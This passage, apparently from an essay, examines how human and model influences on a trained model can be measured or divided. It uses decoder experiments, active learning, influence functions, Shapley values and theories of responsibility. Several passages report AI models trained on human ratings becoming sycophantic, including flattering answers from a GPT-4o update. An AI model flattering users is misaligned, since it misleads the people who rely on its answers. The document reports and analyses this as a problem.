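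The skill was specific to the decoder. Performance dropped when the researchers switched to a newly trained decoder and recovered as soon as they restored the old one. One monkey practised with both and, after four days, completed more than 97% of trials with either. The improvement therefore came from the monkeys, although the frozen decoder determined what they learned.

Abu-Rmileh, Zakkay and colleagues (2019), in *Co-adaptive Training Improves Efficacy*, compared a frozen decoder with an updated one. Eighteen people wearing scalp electrodes aimed a laser in a video game by imagining squeezing a ball with their left or right hand. The researchers retrained everyone's decoder during the first day. For the next three days, they left it unchanged for nine people and retrained it after every run for the other nine. On average, accuracy fell 2.3% with the frozen decoder and rose 11.3% with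 the updated one ($p = 0.023$).

The experiment measures the benefit of updating the decoder, but not how much of that benefit came from changes in the users. Each retraining used only the two latest runs, so later decoders had no more data than earlier ones, and Abu-Rmileh and colleagues infer that the users' brain signals had changed. Retraining may have helped people learn by giving them better feedback, or it may have corrected for small daily differences in electrode position. The group with updated decoders also started lower, at 75.3% compared with 80.1%, which left it more room to improve.

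Abu-Rmileh and colleagues call training with a frozen decoder potentially "paradoxical", because learning may change the signals that the decoder needs. The macaques learned well with a frozen decoder, perhaps because their electrodes were implanted and the researchers chose neurons whose signals stayed stable. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* presents a theory in which a well-chosen fixed decoder allows the best possible performance once the user has learned it, but the theory doesn't make that decoder easy to find in practice.

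Holding a person's behavior constant is harder than holding a model constant. *Brain computer interface learning for systems based on electrocorticography* describes a method in which the user and the decoder take turns adapting. The decoder stays constant for about 15 minutes while the user learns. The user then tries to behave consistently for another 15 minutes, imagining the same movement each time, while the researchers collect data to recalibrate the decoder. But users can still improve without meaning to while they try to stay consistent.

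Freezing a model also shows how people's opinions of it change while the model stays the same. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked 107 online workers to check a supposed AI that marked faces in photographs. The researchers had prepared its answers by hand so that 80% were right in each of three rounds. They told some of the workers that the system was learning from their feedback. Whether or not they were told this, workers thought the system was less accurate in the third round than in the first. In similar experiments with text, perceived accuracy rose over the rounds, although real accuracy was again constant. A user's impression that a model is improving or getting worse is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed.

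### Replacing the person with a program

Many studies of interactive machine learning replace the human teacher with a program that always gives the correct label. In *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning*, Tegen, Davidsson and Persson (2023) tested how well such a program represents real people. Eighteen volunteers taught a simple classifier to distinguish cats from dogs. They had four seconds to label each set of one, three, six or nine images. Once the classifier had enough data, it preselected an answer for each image, which the volunteer could change. The researchers then ran the same sequences of images with every label correct.

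With one or three images on the screen, the classifier learned about as well from people as from the program. With six, it did worse at first when people taught it but mostly caught up. With nine, it did clearly worse when people taught it. Showing people only the images the classifier was unsure about helped. These made up 62% of the total on average. The classifier classified 85% of the hidden images correctly, compared with 64% of those shown.

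The gap may reflect how the system recorded labels rather than poor human judgement. If a volunteer left a preselected answer unchanged, the system stored it as the volunteer's label, even if they had run out of time to look at the image. Suppose someone has time to check and correct four of nine images, and the classifier is right 70% of the time. On average, 1.5 of the five unchecked images will be wrong, so about 17% of the nine "human" labels will be the classifier's mistakes. Training the classifier on these labels reinforces its mistakes, whereas random human slips would sometimes contradict them.

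Tegen and colleagues' comparison measures the total effect of using real people in a hurry, but doesn't separate the effects of slips, missed images and deference to the classifier. Adding a second simulation that makes as many errors as people do, but at random, could help separate them. If the classifier learned better from this simulation than from people, the cause would be the pattern of people's errors and not just the number of them.

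### Swapping the model that learns

An actively selected dataset may suit the model that selected it better than it suits other models. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) tested this in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* with three older kinds of text classifier: a support vector machine (SVM) and two neural networks, a CNN and an LSTM. One classifier selected the texts it was least certain about, another trained on them, and they compared the result with training on the same number of random texts. The LSTM's results on one task, distinguishing objective from subjective sentences, show this effect.

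| How the training sentences were selected | LSTM's accuracy |
|---|---|
| By the LSTM | 87.6% |
| At random | 86.7% |
| By the SVM | 86.3% |
| By the CNN | 85.8% |

The pattern varied by task. Across the text classification results, selected data beat random data 60.9% of the time when the model that selected the data also learned from them, but only 37.5% of the time when a different model learned from them. When the task was finding names in text, data selected by one model consistently beat random data for training another.

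Switching to a different model after data selection caused fewer problems for later language models. In *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on four datasets with three selection methods. They trained the models on up to 1,500 labels and compared average performance both over the whole process and after the first 500 labels.

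| Comparison with random data | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, whole process | 25 of 36 | 9 | 2 |
| Swapped model, whole process | 40 of 72 | 15 | 17 |
| Same model, after 500 labels | 33 of 36 | 2 | 1 |
| Swapped model, after 500 labels | 56 of 72 | 11 | 5 |

The first model's influence on the dataset therefore matters less as the dataset grows. Jelenić and colleagues also found that which texts the models chose depended more on the selection method than on the pairing of models. But their three models are closely related, so the same texts may have been useful for training all of them. *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) reports that even two related models, BERT and ELECTRA, were not interchangeable as selectors in a name-finding task. This is compatible with Lowell and colleagues' good results for name-finding, because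 data selected by one model can be better than random data for training another and still worse than what the second model would have chosen.

These experiments measure only the influence of selection, because the labels came from existing datasets and no labeller had seen a model's prediction. To test suggested labels in the same way, a researcher could have one group label items with suggestions from a first model and another group label the same items without them. The researcher could then train a second model separately on each set of labels. If the second model repeated the first model's unusual mistakes more often when trained on the assisted labels, this would show that the suggestions had influenced those labels.

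Lowell and colleagues point out that checking whether active selection has worked requires also collecting a fairly large random sample, which defeats much of the purpose of active selection. Measuring the effect of suggestions also requires a random sample, but a project can collect it as part of its normal work.

### Withholding suggestions from some items

A project can hide the model's suggestions for a random share of items but still record them. If people match the model more often when they can see its suggestions, the difference is an estimate of the suggestions' effect. Schroeder and colleagues made a similar comparison using a separate control group.

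Suppose a project has 1,000 items and hides the suggestions for 10% of them. Without suggestions, people match the model 70% of the time. If suggestions had no effect, chance alone could still produce a difference between the 100 unassisted items and the other 900. Each label here counts as an independent observation, and 95% of chance differences would be smaller than

$$1.96\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{100} + \tfrac{1}{900}\right)} \approx 0.095$$

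or 9.5 percentage points. A real effect can also fall short of that threshold by bad luck, so the project would detect effects of different sizes with these probabilities:

| Agreement without suggestions | Agreement with suggestions | Chance of a statistically significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 18% |
| 70% | 80% | 55% |
| 70% | 85% | 89% |

Hiding suggestions for 10% of the items would therefore almost certainly reveal an effect as large as the one Schroeder and colleagues found, but would usually miss a five-point effect. About nine-tenths of the uncertainty comes from the 100 unassisted items, so labelling more items with suggestions would barely reduce it. Hiding suggestions for 200 of the 1,000 items would lower the 9.5-point threshold to 7.1, and hiding them for half would lower it to 5.7.

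Rare categories are much harder to check. If 5% of the items concern trust in community organisations, the unassisted sample will contain only about five of them. A difference on those items would have to be around 40 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, so a project studying a rare category should withhold suggestions for more of its items.

Withholding suggestions on some items measures the effect of seeing a suggestion on the item being labelled, but it misses what people have already learned from the model, because the unassisted labels come from people who have seen suggestions on hundreds of other items. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people made nearly as many errors on the critical images after the researchers switched the AI off as while it was advising them. People who had not yet had any advice made far fewer errors, so comparing only the periods with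 and after advice would wrongly suggest that the advice had little effect. A project can measure both effects by also having some labellers who never see suggestions, although it needs enough of them to average out their individual differences.

### Tracing an output back to its labels

The methods so far compare groups of labels or whole training runs. A developer who finds one bad output may want to know which training examples caused it. The direct test is to remove an example, retrain the model and see whether the output changes, but this is too slow to repeat for thousands of examples. Influence functions estimate the change without retraining.

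Suppose a model has been trained on $n$ examples and ended up with parameters $\hat\theta$. Let $\ell(z,\theta)$ be its error on example $z$, and let $f(\theta)$ be the output of interest, such as the score that a reward model gives to a flattering answer. Removing $z$ changes that output by approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

The last term describes how $z$ pulls on the parameters. $H$, the curvature of the average error, measures how strongly the data as a whole constrain them. The first gradient, $\nabla f$, converts the change in the parameters into a change in the output.

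For example, take a model that predicts a single number, the average of the ratings 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, which is 6. With half the squared difference as the error, $H$ is 1, and the estimated effect of removing the 10 is $(6-10)/5 = -0.8$. The true effect is −1, because the other four ratings average 5. With 1,000 ratings, the estimate would be within about 0.1% of the true effect.

Influence estimates are less reliable for neural networks. Koh and Liang, who popularised the method in machine learning with *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), checked it by removing examples and retraining. For a small neural network, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. Large language models require further approximations, which are rarely practical to check by retraining.

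*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies influence functions to reward models to look for biased human judgements, such as preferences for longer or more sycophantic answers. In this kind of search, a developer chooses some trusted comparisons and looks for training labels that make the reward model worse at predicting them. If the developer also likes flattery, the method may not flag labels that reward it.

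The method can also miss a widespread influence. If 50 people accept the same misleading suggestion on similar items, removing any one of their labels may change almost nothing, because the model learns the same thing from the other 49. Each label then seems to have little effect, although together they caused the output. Removing them as a group would be a better test, but the developer must first know which labels belong together.

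### What logs add

An influence function can trace a model's behaviour to a label, but not to the person's reason for giving it. For example, one EvalGen participant gave some outputs low grades only for consistency. Tracing a model's behaviour to those grades would wrongly suggest that the participant disliked the outputs.

Logs can fill in some of this history, provided the project keeps them from the start.

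| What the project records | What a reader can check later |
|---|---|
| Which items the model selected, and why | Whether an example is in the data only because an earlier model was unsure about it |
| The suggestion, and whether the person saw it | Whether the label could have come from that suggestion |
| The person's answer before and after seeing it | Whether the person changed their answer |
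| The version of the rules in force, as CALICO stores | Whether a new rule could explain a change in the labels |

The most informative record contains a person's answers before and after seeing the model's, which Glickman and Sharot's experiment collected for every trial. But asking for a first answer takes time and may make people more reluctant to change their minds, so it alters the process being recorded. An ordinary log of edits is easier to collect but more ambiguous. In Tegen and colleagues' experiment, an unchanged label could mean that the volunteer agreed with the classifier or never looked at the image.

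Developers can combine logs with influence functions. Suppose people changed their answer to match a suggestion on 15% of all items, but on 60 of the 100 items that contributed most to a bad output. This would be a reason to suspect the suggestions, but not proof, because people may be more willing to defer on unusual items, and unusual items can have a large influence on a model regardless of who labels them. If the developers had also withheld suggestions at random, they could compare labels made with and without suggestions on similar items.

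### Measuring a process while both sides move

These methods are easier to interpret when either the human or the model does not change. In an experiment on controlling a cursor with forearm muscles, Madduri and colleagues instead let the user and the decoder adapt together. Gillam (2026) reports in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, a University of Washington account, that the experiment supported a theory that predicts how changing the algorithm affects performance and user behavior.

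In *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Waggoner (2026) accepts that the experiment describes the joint process but objects that it can't isolate how users adapted. The researchers estimated each user's response by fitting a straight-line relation between what happened on the screen and the user's muscle activity. The decoder affects where the cursor goes, so it also affects which situations go into the estimate.

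Suppose a user always pushes in proportion to the cursor's distance from the target, up to a maximum force of 1. With a poor decoder, the cursor is usually 2 units away, so the user pushes with a force of 1 and the fitted slope of force against distance is 0.5. With a better decoder, the cursor is usually 1 unit away, the force is still 1, and the slope is 1. The user seems twice as responsive, despite following the same rule throughout.

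Waggoner's formal proof covers a narrower problem by constructing a user whose behaviour changes without affecting the estimates. Such changes must either cancel out within each measurement period or concern situations that never arise. A lasting change in how someone responds to common situations would normally show up in the estimates. The stronger objection is that the estimate can change when the user doesn't, as in the example above.

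Waggoner suggests adding small random changes to the decoder so that researchers can see how the user responds to changes the user's own behaviour did not cause. Randomly withholding suggestions serves the same purpose in a labelling project, without having to stop the loop. However, both methods mainly reveal people's immediate responses.

Holding either the person or the model fixed avoids the problem by measuring a different process, in which only the other can change. In the earlier two-equation example, where the person starts by accepting 40% of borderline items and the model 80%, the result depends on which of them can change.

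| Who adjusts | Person's final share | Model's final share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person | 60% | 80% |
| Only the model | 40% | 48% |
| Both | 46.7% | 53.3% |

If an experimenter froze the model, it would move the person by 20 points. When both adjust, the person moves by less than 7 because the model moves most of the way toward them. Experiments that freeze one side are still useful because they measure how strongly each side responds to the other, and the equations then predict the joint result correctly. But this works only if people respond to a changing model as they do to a fixed one.

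In Ganguly and Carmena's brain–machine interface experiments, monkeys using a fixed decoder developed a stable pattern of neural activity that they could recall at the start of each day. When the researchers retrained the decoder daily, performance varied more and no such pattern emerged during the experiment. The speed of change seems to matter, because the review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* reports that users whose decoders changed only occasionally showed signs of skill similar to those of users with fixed decoders. A frozen model may therefore be a reasonable substitute for one that changes slowly, but a poor substitute for one that retrains after every few labels.

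## Whether a model's behaviour can be divided into human and model shares

An experiment may show how strongly a person and a model respond to each other without showing that the person produced, say, 60% of the final behaviour and the model 40%. People who ask for such a division may want to know what caused the behaviour, where its content came from, or who should be held responsible for it, and these questions can have different answers.

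Suppose a labeller writes a sample answer telling patients to take a certain medicine with food. The trained model later gives the same advice about another medicine, which works only on an empty stomach. The content came from the labeller, whose advice was right for the original medicine. The training method also contributed by leading the model to apply the advice too widely, as did the user's question. But responsibility for the harm may lie with the company that released the model without testing it on other medicines.

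The easiest question is often who supplied the content, because a project's logs may record who wrote a sentence. Even then, people may not know how much that sentence contributed to the model's behaviour. Content can also have more than one source, as when a person edits a label that a model suggested.

### The argument against division

Amershi and colleagues wrote that the influences of user and system are difficult to separate. A stronger argument is that a model's behaviour has no distinct human and model shares. A finished model's behaviour depends on both the person and the model, and what each contributes depends on the other, since the person responds to the model's outputs and the model learns from those responses. The argument's last premise is that when the effect of one cause depends on another, no way of splitting the result between them is more correct than any other.

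The geneticist Lewontin defended this last premise for genes and environments in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, reprinted from 1974). If two people build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each person's bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we learn nothing useful by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to credit so many inches of a man's height to his genes and the rest to his environment.

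Researchers often ask instead how much of the *variation* in a population comes from each cause. Analysis of variance is the standard method, but Lewontin pointed out that its result depends on which population they study. The same problem arises in the earlier two-equation illustration, in which a person and a model each move towards the other's rate of accepting borderline items. If ten projects follow those equations, and the models start with different tendencies but everyone yields to them equally, the models account for all the variation in the results. If the models all start the same and only some people yield, the people account for all of it, even though the equations are the same.

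Lewontin wanted geneticists to study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. Unlike a percentage, the table shows what would happen if either changed. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, notes wide agreement that when two causes interact, neither deserves particular credit in a single case. But one cause may still be responsible for more of the variation across a population, and Northcott proposes a different way to measure this.

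Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples blur the difference between an effect and the measurable factor behind it. A developer who finds that one team's models accept more applications than another's could make the same mistake, because the finding doesn't show whether the cause is the team's codebook, its deference to suggestions or something else.

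Lewontin allowed one exception. If causes simply add up, so that each has the same effect whatever the other is doing, we can divide the result between them. This exception matters here because two parties can influence each other and still have effects that add up. In the illustration, with the settings used earlier, the model's final share depends on the person's starting tendency $h_0$ and the model's starting tendency $m_0$ as follows:

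$$m^* = \tfrac{2}{3}h_0 + \tfrac{1}{3}m_0$$

Raising the model's starting share by 0.10 raises its final share by about 0.033, whoever the person is. The person's starting tendency therefore has exactly twice the weight of the model's, even though each side adjusts to the other throughout. So mutual influence alone does not make division impossible. The argument against division works only when the causes interact, and whether they do depends on which causes we ask about.

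### Dividing a rise from 40% to 53%

In the illustration, the model ends at about 53.3%. Suppose a developer wants to know why it ended above the person's original 40%.

The rise has two sources. The model had a prior tendency to accept 0.80 of the items instead of 0.40, and the person yielded to the model, moving halfway towards its share ($a = 0.5$) instead of ignoring it ($a = 0$). If retraining always moves the model by $b = 0.8$, the final shares for the four combinations make up a small norm of reaction:

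| | Person ignores the model | Person yields |
|---|---|---|
| Model starts at 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Model starts at 0.80 | 0.480 | 0.533 |

The prior tendency alone adds 0.08, yielding alone adds nothing, and together they add 0.133. The reason is clear from a formula for the rise:

$$m^* - h_0 = \frac{(1-b)(m_0 - h_0)}{1-ab}$$

Yielding increases $a$, which shrinks the denominator and so magnifies the gap between the model's starting tendency and the person's, unless the two tendencies are the same.

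The prior tendency and yielding together add 0.053 more than the sum of their separate effects. A developer who counts the prior tendency first credits it with 0.08 and yielding with the remaining 0.053, while counting yielding first credits the full 0.133 to the prior tendency and nothing to yielding. Neither order describes what happened, because both sources were active in every round.

The Shapley value, a rule from the theory of cooperative games, averages over all the possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the rise produced by a set of sources $S$, and there are $N$ sources in all, then source $i$ gets

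$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $S$ contains the sources counted before $i$. The prior tendency gets $(0.08 + 0.133)/2 \approx 0.107$, and yielding gets $(0.053 + 0)/2 \approx 0.027$. A developer could then report that 80% of the rise came from the model and 20% from the person.

### Whether the Shapley value is a discovery or a convention

The best case for calling these figures a discovery is a theorem that the rule behind them, the Shapley value, is the only one that meets certain reasonable conditions. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, set out the conditions for dividing a total: two sources that always make the same difference get equal shares, a source that never makes a difference gets nothing, and when two problems are added together,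 their shares are added too. They point out that dropping any one condition allows other rules.

Kumar and colleagues explain that *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops the equal-treatment requirement so that it can count causes before their effects. In the illustration, someone might count the model's prior tendency first because it existed before the person saw any output, which gives shares of 0.08 and 0.053. But the person may have been inclined to trust computers long before this model existed.

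The shares also depend on which sources the developer includes. The calculation took the strength of retraining for granted, but if retraining had made the model copy the person completely ($b = 1$), the model would have ended at 0.40. Counting incomplete retraining as a third source changes the result:

| Source | Share with two sources | Share with three sources |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prior tendency | 0.107 | 0.058 |
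| Person's yielding | 0.027 | 0.018 |
| Incomplete retraining | – | 0.058 |

The model's prior tendency now gets 43% of the rise instead of 80%, although the process has not changed. In a similar example from Kumar and colleagues, adding an exact copy of one input to a model changes the other inputs' shares but not the model's predictions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that different ways of setting up the calculation give very different results, and concluded that this makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless in practice.

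That goes a little too far. The theorem does rule out alternatives, but only after the person doing the calculation has chosen the sources, the starting point and the conditions. The four final shares in the norm of reaction are facts about how the illustration behaves, but averaging them is a convention.

A convention can still be better or worse for a purpose. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) compared rules for dividing blame when several agents together do worse than they could have. They found that the Shapley value can give an agent more blame after it has improved its behaviour, which may discourage improvement. Blaming each agent for the harm it could have prevented by changing only its own behaviour avoids this problem, but the total blame can exceed the total harm. In the illustration, removing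 the prior tendency would prevent a rise of 0.133 and removing the yielding would prevent 0.053, which adds up to 0.187, more than the whole rise.

Another of their rules distributes as much blame as possible without giving any person or group more than they could have corrected alone. In this case, it would allow the Shapley split, both order-dependent splits, and everything in between. Choosing among them would require a further rule.

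When shares are used for training, there is a clearer test of them, which is whether they help the learner. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide the reward for an outcome among the actions that led to it, and proves that this leaves the best policy unchanged. A learner can therefore benefit from the shares even if they are not the "true" ones.

### Measuring the human part of a decision

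Another approach is to ask how well a machine's information predicts the final decision. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define human causal responsibility as the part of the uncertainty about a decision that remains once the machine's contribution is known. If $Z$ is the decision and $Y$ is the machine's recommendation, then in the simplest case

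$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

$H$ is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier for spam predictions. A score of 0 means the recommendation completely determines the decision, and a score of 1 means the two are unrelated.

Suppose a model recommends accepting half of all applications, and a person makes the final decision. The person is equally likely to follow either recommendation, so half of the decisions are acceptances and $H(Z)$ is 1 bit.

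| How often the person follows the model | Human responsibility |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| Never | 0 |

The measure is useful for identifying human supervision that contributes little. Someone who approves 99% of recommendations scores 0.08, even with full authority to reject them all. Douer and Meyer modelled a weapon system in which an operator made the final decision on every target. When the operator and the machine had the same priorities, and the machine was more than twice as good at telling targets from non-targets, a rational operator's responsibility fell below 20%. Douer and Meyer warn that claiming such an operator is responsible could expose the operator to unjustified legal liability.

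The table also shows why the score is a poor guide to responsibility in the ordinary sense. The score measures how much a person's decisions vary independently of the model, whether that variation comes from judgement or chance. Someone who decides by tossing a coin therefore scores 1, while someone who always does the opposite of what the model recommends scores 0, because the recommendation predicts every decision.

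The measure also assigns all overlap to the machine. If a doctor and a diagnostic model would each reach the same correct verdict alone, knowing the model's verdict leaves no uncertainty about the doctor's, so the doctor scores 0. The machine would also score 0 if its score were calculated the same way, from the uncertainty that remains once the doctor's verdict is known, so the two scores need not add up to 1.

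In interactive machine learning, the measure also leaves out a person's earlier influence on the model, because it covers only the current decision. If someone trains a spam filter so well that it predicts every one of their decisions, their score is 0, even though the filter learned its recommendations from their labels.

It also assumes a stable pattern of behaviour. Douer and Meyer suggest calculating the score repeatedly while a person or machine is still learning, to see whether it settles. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), they distinguish their model's ideal scores from the question of whether those scores predict how people behave.

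### Questions that have answers without shares

The best reply to the argument against division is that even if there are no true shares, it doesn't matter much, because a developer can still ask what would have happened if one particular thing had been different. In the illustration, the model ended at 0.533. It would have ended at 0.48 if the person had ignored it, and at 0.40 if it had started at 0.40. Both answers are correct, and they don't have to sum to a total.

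These answers are also more useful than shares for deciding what to change. If a model accepts too many applications, the developer wants to know whether hiding its suggestions would help, and by how much. The developer can't work that out from knowing that 20% of the rise was "human". Holding the human or the model fixed, or tracing an output back to its training examples, can provide evidence about particular changes. Lewontin's own proposal supports this reply, since a norm of reaction is a table of answers to such questions.

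*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a simulation of sepsis treatment. A clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient over many steps, and the treatment fails. At step 10, the clinician follows the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation. The paper estimates that, given the recorded history up to that point, overriding the AI and giving a drug to raise blood pressure would have had an 82% chance of success.

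They then try to explain the 82% by first calculating what would have happened if the treatment at step 10 had stayed the same but the clinician and the AI had later acted as they would have after the override. The change in these later actions accounts for about 37 percentage points, and they assign the other 45 to the treatment's effect on the patient's condition. As in the illustration, the order matters, and calculating the effect on the patient first can give different amounts. They use the Shapley value to divide the 37 points between the clinician and the AI. The 82% estimate doesn't depend on the order or on the use of the Shapley value.

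This division still requires a causal model. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that several causal models can fit the same observations but differ on what would have happened otherwise, so they have to make assumptions to choose one. The 82% could be wrong, and it would be hard to check in a real hospital, but that doesn't mean there is no correct figure.

The question also has to be specific. An experiment can test what would have happened if the labellers had not seen the suggestions, but asking what would have happened without any human is too vague for most trained models, since without human labels there might be no trained model at all.

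### The responsibility gap

Knowing what would have happened otherwise doesn't settle who is responsible for a model's behaviour. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that nobody can justly be held responsible for what some machines that learn do. On this view, people are responsible only for what they can control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between actions. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't work as specified, and otherwise the operator is responsible for how they use it. The manufacturer passes control to the operator by providing a manual that explains what the machine will do.

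A machine that keeps learning doesn't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, causing an expensive missed meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings in response to the people using it. In effect, the programmer has handed some of the control to the machine's surroundings, including its users, though each user only wanted to get to another floor. If we can't do without such machines, as Matthias believes, we need a new way of dealing with the gap in responsibility.

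The argument is convincing about particular actions, but it sets too strict a condition for responsibility in general. People are often responsible for risks they chose to take, even if they couldn't predict the exact result. An owner who knows their dog bites can be responsible for a bite without having known whom it would bite. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. This kind of responsibility is the one that matters for most learning systems, but he sets it aside as a different point.

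OpenAI, for example, could not have predicted each flattering answer from its GPT-4o update, but it chose to train the model on users' ratings and to release it without a test for sycophancy.

Blame is also only one kind of responsibility. A company might owe an explanation, a repair or compensation even if nobody there was careless. If a harm was unforeseeable, there may be nobody to blame, but lawmakers or the parties to a contract can still decide in advance who must explain the failure and who must pay. Matthias himself notes that society already shares the cost of some accidents through taxes and insurance.

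### The moral crumple zone

In practice, the danger may be that the wrong person is blamed, rather than nobody. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person blamed for a failure they had little control over. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

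One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, so operators had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full. Managers had also failed to deal with filters that kept clogging, and a clogged filter had set off the failures.

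In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled while Uber's system was driving. Elish notes that press coverage soon focused on the safety driver in the front seat, who faced possible criminal charges.

The operators still had some control, however. They shut off the pumps, and there were concerns that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. It can be fair to blame them for those actions and also to blame the people who designed the control room or disabled the brakes. Elish's cases are better evidence that public attention can stop too early, at the operators, than that the operators were innocent.

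Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its technicians had typed commands that triggered a software fault, so they could easily have become the crumple zone, but the press and the lawsuits focused on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish suggests that this was partly because investigators had months to find the cause before the accidents became public. If so, good records and careful investigation can reduce the risk of misplaced blame when humans and machines share control.

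Labelling projects can attribute a model's errors to people. Tegen and colleagues' system recorded a classifier's unchecked guesses as volunteers' labels, so a wrong guess would later look like a volunteer's mistake. A company could defend a biased model by saying that people had reviewed every label, even if those people had seen the model's answer first and had less than a minute for each item.

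### Which human

The term "human share" also hides differences between the people involved. A designer using Crayons labels the pixels, decides what counts as skin and uses the finished classifier. In a large language model project, different people label the data, decide what the labels mean and use the model, and some have much more power than others.

| Party | What they usually decide | What they usually can't change |
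|---|---|---|
| Labeller | The answer for each item | The rules, the time allowed and whether suggestions appear |
| Rule writer | The wording of the codebook or rubric | How strongly training rewards each label |
| Developer | The data, the training method and the release | What each user asks for |
| User | What to ask, whether to rely on the answer, and sometimes a rating | How the company uses that rating |

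Other people's decisions can shape labellers' answers. In the experiments described earlier, the researchers chose to highlight a model's suggestions, require a correction after each rejection, or allow only three minutes per question.

The Shapley calculation attributed 0.027 of the rise to the person's yielding, and this was labelled the person's share. But if a developer made the person yield by highlighting suggestions or setting a short time limit, some or all of that 0.027 should be attributed to the developer. The third source, incomplete retraining, was already the developer's choice. Dividing behaviour between "human" and "model" therefore leaves out the developer, who influences both.

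Labellers can reject a suggestion or report that a rule makes no sense, and careless or dishonest ones can do real damage. But a rater in RLHF has little chance to notice that many separate judgements are training a model to flatter. The developer can see all the judgements and test the resulting model, which is a good reason to expect more from the developer, whatever the causal shares turn out to be.

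Users differ in how much power they have over a model's behaviour. A musician who trains the Wekinator can inspect the result at once and retrain it. A person who gives a chatbot a thumbs-up may not know that the rating will affect how the model responds to anyone else. Even if millions of these ratings together have a large effect, that doesn't make each user answerable for the result.

### Why entangled causes don't remove responsibility

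Courts have long dealt with harms that they can't divide neatly by cause. In a well-known example discussed by Ferey and Dehez (2016) in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, two people carelessly light separate fires, which merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. Under the usual legal test, a person caused a harm only if it wouldn't have happened without their action. This test clears each of them, because the other's fire would have destroyed the house anyway. Ferey and Dehez say that holding neither liable would violate common sense and basic principles of justice.

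In another of their cases, three people carelessly lean on a parked car at the same time, and their combined force destroys it. None of them was necessary, and none could have destroyed it alone. Similarly, in the earlier case of a model that learns the same thing from 50 similar labels, each label contributed even though none was necessary. Whether the labellers are to blame is a separate question, because they may have followed their instructions perfectly, whereas the people leaning on the car were careless.

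Entanglement would excuse someone if it kept them from knowing about the danger or doing anything about it. That may be true of a labeller who sees one item at a time, but it is less likely to be true of a developer who sets up the loop, knows that people tend to follow suggestions, and retrains the model on their answers. A developer who later says that nobody can separate the influences is describing a foreseeable result of their own design. If they could have collected some labels without showing suggestions and chose not to, they are also partly at fault for the lack of evidence.

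The law can also settle what the victim is owed before it settles anyone's share. In some cases, a victim can recover the full amount from one wrongdoer, who must then claim from the others. Ferey and Dehez propose the Shapley value as a benchmark for dividing the cost at that stage, while leaving room for other rules. In the case of the two fires, it divides the cost equally. The Principles of European Tort Law, a set of model rules, presume equal shares when several activities probably contributed to a harm but none caused all of it or any identifiable part.

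The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, apportions damages in two steps, first by causation and then by responsibility. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) shows that a weighted version of the Shapley value matches this process. For a trained model, the weights could reflect what each party knew and could change. Anyone choosing those weights would have to justify them, because they can't be derived from the training data.
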